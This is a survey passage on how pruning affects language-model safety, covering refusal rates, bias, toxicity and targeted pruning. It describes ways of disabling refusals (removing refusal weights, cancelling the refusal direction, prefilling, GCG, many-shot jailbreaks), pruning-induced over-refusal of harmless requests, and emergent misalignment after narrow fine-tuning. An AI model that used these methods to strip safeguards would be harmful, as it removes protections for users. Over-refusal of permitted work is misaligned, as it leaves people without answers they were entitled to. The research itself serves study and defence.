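*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) is an influential predecessor of these comparisons. According to *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025), the 2024 paper extended a trust evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to quantized and pruned models. Its main finding, as summarized in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), was that the effects of compression differ greatly between dimensions of trust. The 2026 scores support this finding.

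### Refusals after structured pruning

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, measured refusals in Llama-2 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma-3 12B on prompts from WildJailbreak, which contains harmful and harmless requests in adversarial wording. They started from Probe Pruning, a method that chooses which channels (individual inputs to a linear layer) to skip for each batch of prompts. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, the method skips 30% of the inputs to the last linear layer in each half of every block except the first six and last three.

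Their own version, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, tries to keep the channels that matter for refusing. It first records how active each channel is on general web text, on harmless adversarial prompts and on harmful ones. It then handles each new batch in five steps:

1. It selects the tokens with the largest internal values and builds a small probe from them.
2. It runs the probe a few layers ahead and measures how active each channel becomes.
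3. It compares this activity with the harmless and harmful records. If the harmful record is closer by a set margin, a gate opens.
4. It ranks the channels by a score that combines weights and activity, much as Wanda does, and drops the lowest. If the gate is open, it first reserves places for the channels most active on harmful prompts.
5. It runs the full prompts through the channels that remain.

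The comparison in the third step uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. After scaling each set of activities to sum to 1, the method computes

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

where $p_c$ is channel $c$'s share of activity in the probe and $q_c$ its share in a record. Take two channels and a probe with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. If the harmful record is (0.8, 0.2) and the harmless one (0.4, 0.6), the divergences are 0.03 and 0.18, so the probe looks harmful and the gate should open. The paper prints the condition as harmful minus harmless divergence exceeding the margin, which would open the gate for harmless prompts instead. Its diagram describes the intended direction.

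To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a layer has ten channels. At a ratio of 0.3, it keeps seven, normally the seven with the highest scores. When the gate is open, it keeps the three channels most active on harmful prompts regardless of their scores, plus the four highest-scoring channels among the rest.

On Llama-2, the refusal rate was 32% with random channel pruning, 38% with Probe Pruning and 57% with the protected version. Protection raised the rate relative to Probe Pruning by 37% on a second model and by 13% on Gemma-3. The second model is evidently Qwen2.5, though the text repeats the name Llama-2.

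These rates compare pruned models with one another. Patel and colleagues also checked how often each pruned model made the same decision to refuse or answer as the unpruned model, to see how pruning had changed the original behaviour.

| | Probe Pruning, ratio 0.15 | Protected, ratio 0.15 | Probe Pruning, ratio 0.3 | Protected, ratio 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 70% | 81% | 62% | 74% |
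| Qwen2.5 14B | 89% | 92% | 82% | 86% |

Protection helped, and it did so without simply making the models refuse more of everything, since that would have lowered agreement on harmless prompts. But even with protection, Llama-2 departed from its original decision on a quarter of the prompts. (The paper's text gives somewhat different figures from its table for Llama-2, with the same ranking.)

The method assumes that the channels most active on harmful prompts include those that produce refusals. Some of these channels may only represent the harmful topic. Reserving an equal number of other channels would have tested this, but Patel and colleagues report no such control.

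Removing whole blocks lowers refusal rates too. Dhoka and colleagues removed between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% after. They didn't judge whether the new answers were harmful, and many may have been useless, since performance on mathematics and function calling had collapsed in all four models.

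### Toxicity and the quality of text

*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed of the older studies. It covers Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, each at 7 and 13 billion weights. The researchers compressed these four models using four pruning methods, at 10% to 60% sparsity, and three quantization methods, which gave them 144 models including the originals.

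In the toxicity test, each model continued the opening of a text, and a classifier scored the continuation. Llama-2's scores tended to fall as sparsity rose. After heavy magnitude pruning, they dropped almost to zero because the continuations were broken text in which the classifier detected no insults.

Pruning can lower a model's toxicity score without making the model any better at avoiding abuse. Suppose a dense model writes 100 readable continuations, ten of them toxic. After pruning, it writes 40 readable continuations, four of them toxic, and 60 strings of nonsense. Measured toxicity has fallen from 10% to 4%, but 10% of the readable continuations are still toxic. A real improvement would lower the rate among readable continuations, so papers should report the share of readable text alongside the toxicity score.

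The same effect seems to appear in newer models. With Probe Pruning, Llama-2's toxicity score peaked at a pruning ratio of 0.2, then fell. Patel and colleagues warn that the decline may reflect flatter, less coherent writing. So the direction of change can depend on the highest pruning ratio tested.

Multiple-choice tests of bias don't require the model to write, so broken text can't improve the score in this way. On these tests, *Beyond Perplexity* found that bias stayed level or rose with sparsity, except under magnitude pruning, where it changed erratically. Scores for particular groups changed more than the average did.

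The study also found that Llama-2 13B already predicted "standard" English better than African American English before pruning, and that pruning raised perplexity on both without narrowing the gap. Even with half its weights removed, the model predicted "standard" English better than the dense model predicted African American English.

### Bias in newer models

Rath and Maliakkal tested three newer models on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is always the right answer. They pruned each model in three ways (at random, by magnitude and with Wanda) at four levels of sparsity. The table shows the share of stereotyped answers, which would be about 33% if a model guessed at random.

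| | Dense | Wanda, 50% | Wanda, 70% | Perplexity: dense, 50%, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 8.9, 13.1, 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 4.4, 4.5, 7.1 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 4.4, 5.7, 19.4 |

Mistral at 50% sparsity is the worrying case because it chose the stereotyped answer far more often than guessing would produce, even though its perplexity hardly changed. Gemma at 70% sparsity, by contrast, chose "unknown" 33.7% of the time, the stereotyped answer 33.2% and the third option 33.1%. Random guessing would produce about the same split, so the fivefold rise in Gemma's stereotyped answers probably reflects a loss of ability to answer the questions at all.

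Rath and Maliakkal conclude from their Mistral results that, in general, the pruning method that best preserves language amplifies bias most, which they call the "Smart Pruning Paradox". Their results on the other two models don't support this at 50% sparsity, where Wanda left bias unchanged. Magnitude pruning at that level gave about 6% stereotyped answers on Gemma, 41% on Mistral and 34% on Phi. Neither method was safer on all three models.

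Bias can be measured in summaries as well as in answers to multiple-choice questions. *Less Is More?* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested whether pruned models' summaries of political tweets and product reviews kept the balance of opinion in the sources. If half the reviews of a product are negative, a fair summary gives the complaints about half its space. Fairness generally fell as sparsity rose towards 40%, the highest level compared, though the decline varied by task and method.

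### What makes the damage larger or smaller

The pattern of removal seems to matter more than the choice between SparseGPT and Wanda. Lin and colleagues' three TrustLLM scores other than fairness, which was erratic, fell by an average of 3.2 points with unstructured pruning, 4.9 with the 4:8 pattern and 8.8 with the 2:4 pattern. The average drop was 4.8 points for SparseGPT and 6.5 for Wanda.

Yang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their highest trust score for a pruned model, 94, came from LLM-Pruner, which deletes whole structures. But LLM-Pruner also reduced ability the most, leaving Llama-2 7B with 24% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model can score well on TruthfulQA because it lacks the knowledge to repeat a misconception, so a high trust score from a model this weak is weak evidence in favour of structured pruning.

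Studies disagree about how much the calibration set matters. Huang and colleagues calibrated on one-sided, balanced or mixed opinions and found that this choice affected the fairness of summaries less than the pruning method did. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, found very large effects, though on abilities, not safety. They pruned Llama-3.1 8B to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT. The model kept 0.4% of its original score on programming tasks when calibrated on ordinary web text, and 52% when calibrated on an even mixture of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics. This loss was not visible in average accuracy on two commonsense tests, which differed by less than 3 points across the four calibration sets compared.

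Sparsity may explain part of the disagreement. In the same experiments, the mixture's average advantage over web text across all abilities grew from 4.6 points at 30% sparsity to 18.8 at 60%, whereas Huang and colleagues pruned no further than 40%. The advantage was also more than four times as large with SparseGPT as with Wanda. Chhabra and Khalili's result with refusal examples suggests that refusals depend on calibration in a similar way, at least under adversarial suffixes.

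The level of sparsity at which damage starts varies. In *Beyond Perplexity*, pruned models began to differ clearly from the originals at about 40%. Bias in Mistral had risen sharply by 50%, but in Gemma and Phi it didn't rise until between 50% and 70%. Under Probe Pruning at a ratio of 0.15, Llama-2 changed whether it refused or answered on 30% of prompts. These ratios cover different parts of the models, so they can't be compared directly.

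Training after pruning restores ability more reliably than safety. Xu, Gupta and colleagues pruned Llama-2 7B to 50% sparsity either before or after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. The unpruned fine-tuned model scored 5.9 on MT-Bench, which grades conversational answers out of 10. With unstructured Wanda, the score was 5.3 when the model was pruned before fine-tuning and 3.9 when it was pruned after. Pruning before fine-tuning also kept toxicity on one test at or below the original 0.10%, while pruning after raised it to as much as 0.75%. But the models pruned before fine-tuning gave more biased answers overall on the multiple-choice tests.

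The data used for healing largely determines how often a pruned model refuses. Dhoka and colleagues healed their models on answers written by the unpruned versions, which also passed on the originals' faults. After healing on an even mixture that included refusals, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of harmless prompts, up from 51% before pruning. SmolLM2 refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones after the same treatment. With a mixture designed to restore abilities, those rates were 43% and 8%.

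Low-rank compression, which replaces a large grid of weights with the product of two thinner ones, has similarly mixed effects. Asante and colleagues used it to halve the size of Llama-2 13B. The compressed models revealed fewer email addresses memorized from training data and often resisted adversarially altered inputs better. But they leaked more personal details from the current conversation, and their accuracy on ethical judgements fell by up to 40% when the prompt gave no examples. When the prompt included examples of successful leaks, they leaked slightly less than the original. The researchers attribute this to the compressed models being worse at following the examples, so it is another case where a loss of ability improves a safety score.

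### The average effect

The table shows the direction of change in each pruning study. For studies that tried several methods or levels of pruning, it shows the general tendency.

| Study | Models | Method | Sparsity | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Gemma-1.1 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | SparseGPT, Wanda | Unstructured; 50% in patterns | Four TrustLLM scores | Robustness worse throughout, ethics and privacy mostly worse, fairness mixed |
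| Patel and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, Qwen2.5 14B | Probe Pruning | 15% and 30% of selected channels | Agreement with dense model on refusing | Worse |
| Dhoka and colleagues | Four models, 1.2–1.7B | Removing blocks | 12.5–25% of blocks | Refusal of unsafe prompts | Worse in all four |
| Rath and Maliakkal | Gemma-2 9B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 mini | Wanda | 10–70% | Stereotyped answers | Little change at first, then worse |
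| Huang and colleagues | TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 2B, Llama-3 8B | Several, unstructured | Up to 40% | Balance of summaries | Generally worse |
| Xu and colleagues (2024) | Llama-2 and Tülu-2, 7B and 13B | Four methods | 10–60% | Toxicity; bias | Toxicity lower as text degrades; bias level or worse |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B | SparseGPT, Wanda, LLM-Pruner | 50% | Robustness and truthfulness | Worse |

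Ordinary pruning makes models less safe on average. No single figure captures the loss, because robustness and refusal scores measure different things. On the TrustLLM scores, the average loss is about 4 points, and for some models it is close to 1. Refusal rates can fall far more. Small models that had whole blocks removed went from refusing a large majority of unsafe prompts to refusing half or fewer. Most of these experiments removed much more than the light attention-only pruning of Hasan and colleagues, so they don't rule out a safety gain at that level. But they make a gain unlikely when pruning is heavy enough to save much memory or time.

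## Pruning aimed at refusal or at harmful answers

Which weights are pruned can affect a model's refusals far more than how many are pruned. When Chhabra and Khalili removed half of Llama-2's weights with Wanda, the model refused plain harmful requests about as often as before. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed less than 3% of Llama-2's weights, chosen for their role in refusals, and the model almost stopped refusing. Other researchers have since used targeted pruning to make refusals more robust, or to remove the weights that harmful answers depend on.

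### The weights behind refusals

In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 Chat, Wei and colleagues isolated weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but little for following ordinary instructions. Removing these weights from the 7B model raised the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests from zero to over 90%. This rate counts every non-refusal, including useless answers. The pruned model still worked, with average accuracy on six general tests staying above 50%, compared with 58% for the unpruned model. Guessing would score about 38%, so the loss of ability can be larger than it looks.

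They also removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, including any that the model needed for ordinary instructions. Refusals disappeared again, but accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so refusing uses many of the same weights as everything else the model does. The 3% figure covers only the weights used mainly for refusing.

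The 3% figure is not fixed. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues disabled refusals in Llama-3.1 8B with two different sets of weights, one about 2,600 times smaller than the other. The two sets had similar effects on behaviour but shared almost no weights. *Tripwire* (2026), a proposed defence against jailbreaks, cites two 2025 studies in which zeroing under 0.6% of the neurons in a layer was enough to disable refusals. It seems that removing any one of several small sets of weights can break refusals.

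Wanda and SparseGPT are calibrated on web text, so nothing in that calibration specifically protects refusal weights. At 50% sparsity, either method could remove all of these weights or none, and the sparsity figure doesn't show how many were removed. This could help explain why pruning methods differ so much in their effect on refusals. In Chhabra and Khalili's test, Llama-2 lost many of its refusals after magnitude pruning but almost none after Wanda. Counting the refusal weights each method removes would test this explanation directly.

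The location of these weights may also matter. Wei and colleagues found that the weights most important for refusals and those most important for ordinary instructions overlapped less in the MLP layers than in the attention layers. Hasan and colleagues got the most refusals when they pruned only the attention layers, possibly in part because this left the more specialized MLP weights intact, though neither study tested this connection.

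Orgad and colleagues then found that, in each of three models, removing the refusal weights from five to seven consecutive blocks (11% to 16% of the total) disabled refusals as effectively as removing them from every block. Deleting whole blocks to save memory could therefore affect refusals very differently depending on where the blocks are. Dhoka and colleagues, who saw refusals fall in all four of their models, didn't compare locations.

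Wei and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, removing the weights that mattered least for refusals. Accuracy stayed above 50%, and the model became slightly harder to attack by manipulating how it picks its next token. When they removed random weights instead, accuracy was already below 50% at 10% sparsity, and the model was noticeably less safe. Pruning the weights with the lowest scores on refusals amounts to calibrating on refusals, which also preserved resistance to adversarial suffixes in Chhabra and Khalili's experiments.

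A model can lose its refusals in later training even if its refusal weights stay intact. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions raised the attack success rate on Llama-2 to 94%. When Wei and colleagues kept the training from changing the 67% of weights most important for refusals, the rate still reached 89%. Apparently, changing the remaining weights is enough to bypass the refusals. Training a pruned model to recover its performance might also weaken its refusals, even if the pruning spared every refusal weight.

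### Spreading refusals over more neurons

If refusals depend on few neurons, one remedy is to train the model to refuse without them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, do this by alternating pruning and retraining. A neuron here is one output of a linear layer in the MLP half of a block, together with all the weights that feed it. The method has five steps:

1. It ranks neurons by how differently they respond to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts.
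2. It freezes the top-ranked neurons and prunes the most important of them.
3. It trains the rest of the model on pairs of answers to the same request, raising the probability of the safer answer relative to the other.
4. After a set number of training steps, it prunes the next group of frozen neurons, and so on until all of them are gone.
5. It restores every pruned neuron.

The finished model has all its original neurons, so the method doesn't make it smaller. Pruning is used only to force other parts of the model to learn to refuse. The training set was small, with 1,000 pairs of answers, 850 ordinary instructions and 150 harmless prompts from XSTest.

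Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then attacked the original and retrained versions of four models. Two of the attacks, TwinBreak and NeuroStrike, search for safety neurons and prune them. A third cancels the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusing. The table gives StrongREJECT scores for these three attacks, where a higher score means a more harmful answer. The last column gives the average success rate of ten attacks that only reword the prompt.

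| | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction cancelled | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

Every score fell, including those for attacks not used in the training. The weakest results were for Llama-3.2 3B and for NeuroStrike on Qwen3. With three times as many rounds of pruning, TwinBreak's scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

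To test whether some of this gain came from the additional safety training alone, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko retrained Gemma-2 in several other ways and measured the TwinBreak score each time. The score fell from 0.71 to 0.52 without pruning, to 0.50 with random neurons pruned, to 0.38 with all the safety neurons pruned at the start, and to 0.23 with them pruned gradually. The additional training accounts for a good part of the improvement, but the choice of neurons and the gradual schedule together account for more.

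The side effects were small. Over-refusal was 1% to 4% on 100 harmless XSTest prompts, about the same as before, but the training set contained 150 other prompts from the same benchmark. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by −3.7 to +3.0 points, and TruthfulQA rose by 9 to 14 points.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude attacks that fine-tune the model on harmful data, and they don't test ordinary compression. A model whose refusals depend on more neurons should, in principle, lose fewer refusals when pruned with a method like Wanda. Pruning the original and retrained models to the same sparsity would test that. *Mask2Shield* (2026) describes a similar defence, which trains the model to refuse while the outputs of its main safety neurons are set to zero, but lets all weights change during training.

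### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues target a model's ability to write harmful answers once refusal fails. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), looks for weights that support harmful answers but that harmless tasks don't need.

The first step is to collect examples of the behaviour. For each model, the researchers took 412 harmful requests from AdvBench and had a jailbroken copy of the same model answer them. They then measured how well the original model predicts those answers, using the loss

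$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})$$

A higher loss means that the model is less likely to write the answer. The score of a weight is its value times the gradient of this loss, averaged over the examples:

$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss changes by approximately $-I(W_{ij})$. This approximation, made separately for each weight, treats the loss as linear over that change.

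Suppose weights A and B both equal 0.5, with a gradient of −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B. Their scores are −0.1 and +0.1. Zeroing A would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely, so A is a candidate for removal. B already makes the answer less likely, so it must be kept. The score that Wei and colleagues used in 2024 has the same form but drops the sign, so A and B would count as equally important.

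The second step protects harmless abilities. Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and their answers, this time without the sign, since a large effect in either direction suggests that the weight matters. The method removes the weights that are high on the harmful list and absent from the harmless one:

$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) - S_{\text{harmless}}(p)$$

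Here $q$ and $p$ are the shares of weights on the two lists. For Llama-3.1 8B, the harmful list held 0.004% of the weights (about 320,000) and the harmless list held 0.07%. The researchers report removing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights across their models. That is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-weight model, so most of the weights on Llama's harmful list must also have been on the harmless list.

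They chose both shares using separate validation requests, aiming to nearly eliminate harmful answers with the least loss of factual knowledge. The main models were Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, all trained to follow instructions.

### How much harm is left

The tests used 150 requests from another collection, HEx-PHI, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech. A model that simply refused more often would also score well, so Orgad and colleagues added jailbreaks to get past the refusals. The table shows StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning for five of the jailbreaks. The test of many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds of invented examples of compliance before the request, used a different set of 400 requests.

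| | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| Translation plus role-play | 0.24 → 0.001 | 0.15 → 0.001 | 0.34 → 0.002 |
| Many-shot, 256 examples | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 0.28 → 0.002 | not tested | not tested |
| Request encoded in Base64 | not tested | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.11 → 0.03 |

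Scores fell in every case except many-shot prompting with 16 examples on Llama, where the score was slightly higher on the pruned model (0.25) than on the original (0.22). Many-shot prompting in general still worked fairly well on the pruned Llama. The researchers didn't try GCG on the pruned Qwen models because it barely worked on the unpruned ones, and Llama can't decode Base64.

The hardest test disables refusals and also writes the opening of the harmful answer for the model, a technique called prefilling. Under this combination, Llama scored 0.67 before pruning and 0.35 after. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 at 14 billion weights and 0.46 at 32 billion, so Llama and the larger Qwen model still had substantial scores. On AdvBench requests held back from the pruning data, pruning reduced scores by 92% to 97% under the same attacks. The method seems less effective on requests from a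 new source, though the comparison isn't exact because the AdvBench figures come from the best result over a range of sparsity levels.

When a pruned model can't refuse, its answers to harmful requests are often incoherent. Orgad and colleagues show examples in which Llama repeats a garbled warning and Qwen repeats a single letter. A pruned model can also respond with a safe alternative. The loss is selective, since the same models remain about as coherent as before on ordinary trivia questions.

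### Checking that the choice of weights matters

As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random weights, matched for size, from each grid. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. The result rules out the number of weights removed as the cause, though deleting 60,000 arbitrary weights out of 8 billion would probably have little effect anyway.

A stricter control kept the top-ranked weights and removed the next group. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less, and the difference grew under stronger attacks. On Llama, it damaged instruction following more than removing the top group did. The ranking is therefore informative, although the boundary between the weights that matter and those that don't is gradual.

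The method can't isolate every ability this cleanly. When Orgad and colleagues targeted factual knowledge by using trivia questions instead of harmful requests, the model's ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in step with its factual accuracy. Facts seem to depend on weights that the model uses for many purposes.

Different kinds of harmful answers, by contrast, share weights. The researchers selected weights using only one category, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as privacy violations. They first removed from the pruning data any request that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for one kind of harm still substantially reduced most other kinds. The weights chosen for different categories overlapped considerably with each other but barely overlapped with those chosen for trivia.

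This makes it unlikely that B-TAP merely deletes what a model knows about malware. But the model had learned to refuse all these categories, so the categories could also share weights because they are all forbidden topics.

### Base and aligned models

To see where this separation comes from, Orgad and colleagues pruned models at different stages of training. The table shows how much pruning could reduce the harmfulness score without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The first results column gives results with prefilling alone. The second gives results with prefilling and refusals disabled, which is possible only for models trained to follow instructions.

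| | Prefilling | Prefilling, refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 57% | – |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruct | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 97% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruct | 96% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 18% | – |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 90% | 40% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 47% | – |
| OLMo-3 7B, after long-context training | 78% | – |
| OLMo-3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
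| OLMo-3 7B, after preference training | 98% | 94% |
| OLMo-3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't yet had instruction or safety training. In Llama, Mistral and OLMo, pruning could remove much less of the harmfulness from the base model than from the version with that training. Qwen is an exception, but its base model already refused or cautioned in 48% of its answers under prefilling, so its original training data probably included refusals.

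OLMo is the most informative case because its developers released checkpoints from the whole training process. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, pruning cut harmfulness by 82%. With refusals disabled, the reduction was only 39%, so most of the gain came from extra refusals. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, the reduction was 94% even with refusals disabled.

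Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training first installs refusals and later concentrates the weights that harmful answers depend on. They call the second change "mechanistic compression", though it doesn't make the model smaller. Mistral's instruct model supports the idea, since it had no explicit safety training and its gain largely disappeared without refusals. But later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind. Isolating the effect of safety training would require two copies of a model that receive the same amount of training and differ only in whether it includes safety data.

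Model size also matters. Among the Qwen2.5 instruct models under prefilling, the researchers couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion weights. They could at 7 billion, but with a significant loss of general ability, and the separation was best at 14 and 32 billion. This limits the method's use for the small models that people run on phones.

### Emergent misalignment

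Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow field can make it give harmful or unethical answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested whether removing certain weights beforehand would stop the behaviour from spreading. Their three training sets covered bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice.

For each field, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 more prompts. They scored weights by their contribution to those answers, then pruned the original model. Finally, they fine-tuned the pruned model on the same kind of bad advice and asked it eight open-ended questions. A GPT-4o judge scored the answers, and only coherent, misaligned answers on other topics counted.

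Pruning reduced emergent misalignment for every model and field. When a user said they were bored, a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice suggested street racing at night, while the version pruned before fine-tuning suggested daydreaming about big changes in life. In most cases, pruning weights found with one field also reduced the effect of fine-tuning on another. Pruning random weights didn't help.

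The pruned models still seem to have learned from the fine-tuning. When the researchers tested them on the prompts used to select the weights, they gave bad advice in the trained field about as readily as the unpruned models. Pruning reduced how far this behaviour spread beyond that field. It also sometimes reduced the models' abilities. Qwen2.5 14B became clearly worse at programming after pruning based on the extreme-sports data.

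Removing the weights behind harmful answers affected emergent misalignment only occasionally, and much more weakly. A model that has lost much of its ability to help with crimes on request may therefore still learn bad behaviour from fine-tuning, so the two problems need separate tests.

### Side effects and recovery

Pruning aimed at harmful answers left general ability mostly intact. Accuracy on trivia fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5 14B. Instruction following declined most, which Orgad and colleagues attribute partly to over-refusal.

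Standard benchmarks revealed little of how bad the over-refusal could be. The researchers wrote a set of harmless questions about financial advice, a subject close to topics that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. Llama refused 2% of these questions before pruning and 70% after. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B version apologized first in 73% of cases.

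Prefilling also got past the pruned models' refusals to explain why something was harmful. They could still do so, though somewhat less well. On a five-point scale, the quality of their explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen2.5 14B. Both models still recognized at least 90% of harmful requests, but Llama labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%. A company that wanted to use such a model to moderate content would have to deal with both the refusals and the false alarms.

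The loss of harmful answers is not permanent either. Fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples largely restored the StrongREJECT scores, which suggests that pruning disrupts a model's ability to write harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them. The recovery was incomplete, since a second judge, which rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, gave the pruned models lower marks. Some of their answers had numbered steps and the right vocabulary but no usable content. This reversibility is still a serious weakness for an openly released model, since anyone can fine-tune it.

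### Pruning "unsafe tickets"

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim with far heavier pruning. They suppose that some subnetworks, the "unsafe tickets", produce harmful answers, and they try to remove those subnetworks. The term comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do its job alone.

The method needs no gradients. It runs a model on many prompts, has a classifier sort the answers into safe and unsafe, and picks 32 varied examples of each. It then computes Wanda scores over the tokens of the answers, ignoring the prompts, and divides the unsafe score by the safe one:

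$$I = \frac{S'_u}{S'_s + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Both scores include the size of the same weight, so that size nearly cancels out, and the ratio mostly compares how active the weight's input is during unsafe and safe answers. If an input's activity is 6 in unsafe answers and 2 in safe ones, every weight attached to it scores about 3. B-TAP can give two weights on the same input different scores because each has its own gradient.

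The method next finds the layer with the highest combined score and removes 10% of that layer's weights. It then recalculates the scores and repeats until it has removed about 3% of the model. The best version tries several sequences of removals and favors those that make unsafe answers less likely while keeping safe ones likely. In Mistral 7B, 3% is over 200 million weights, thousands of times as many as B-TAP removed from Llama.

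Pruning works much less well without the stepwise search. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of Mistral's weights uniformly in a single pass, the unsafe rate fell only from 22.8% to 11.2%, and the usefulness of ordinary answers dropped from 8.1 to 2.7 out of 10. The table shows the best version's results for six models.

| | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
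| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.1 → 7.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.8 → 7.7 |
| Mistral-Small 23B | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.9 → 8.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.4 → 7.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.4 → 6.5 |
| Llama-3 8B, altered by fine-tuning | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.6 → 7.1 |

Mistral 7B's refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Its over-refusal rate doubled but rose by fewer percentage points, so the balanced score improved from about 67% to 74%. The model therefore got somewhat better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its usefulness score fell by about one point out of ten, which is considerable for a method meant to preserve usefulness.

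The unsafe rates are probably somewhat too low. An answer counts as unsafe only if the classifier flags it and it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The list includes "illegal" and "As an", so a harmful answer containing either one counts as safe. The pruned model may use such phrases more often than the unpruned model, which would exaggerate the improvement.

Si and colleagues found that pruning made the model less likely to produce the first words of unsafe answers and some dangerous details later in the text, such as the word "nitroglycerin". This suggests that pruning may do more than make the model refuse more often. But unlike Orgad and colleagues, they didn't disable refusals to see whether the pruned model could still write harmful answers. Automated jailbreaks still worked, though less often. The success rate of PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a request until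 another complies, fell from 54.0% to 21.8%, and that of GCG fell from 53.2% to 17.5%.

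## How abilities collapse as density falls

The experiments above compared models at a few levels of sparsity. Other studies remove more and more of a network and track when it stops working. They usually find that abilities survive a lot of pruning and then disappear quickly, which researchers have called a collapse, a cliff or a phase transition. If the loss really is sudden, we can infer little about a model at 50% sparsity from testing it at 40%. Most of this evidence concerns general abilities, such as predicting text and solving problems, rather than refusals.

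### Percolation and phase transitions

Percolation theory describes how a network breaks into disconnected pieces as it loses links. Suppose workers in a huge city with a square street grid close randomly chosen street segments one at a time. As long as more than half of the segments are open, a driver can almost certainly find a route across the city. Once fewer than half are open, the grid splits into separate neighbourhoods and no route across exists. This is a phase transition, an abrupt change in how a whole system behaves when a gradually changing quantity reaches a critical value. Here the quantity is density, the share of segments still open, and its critical value is 50%.

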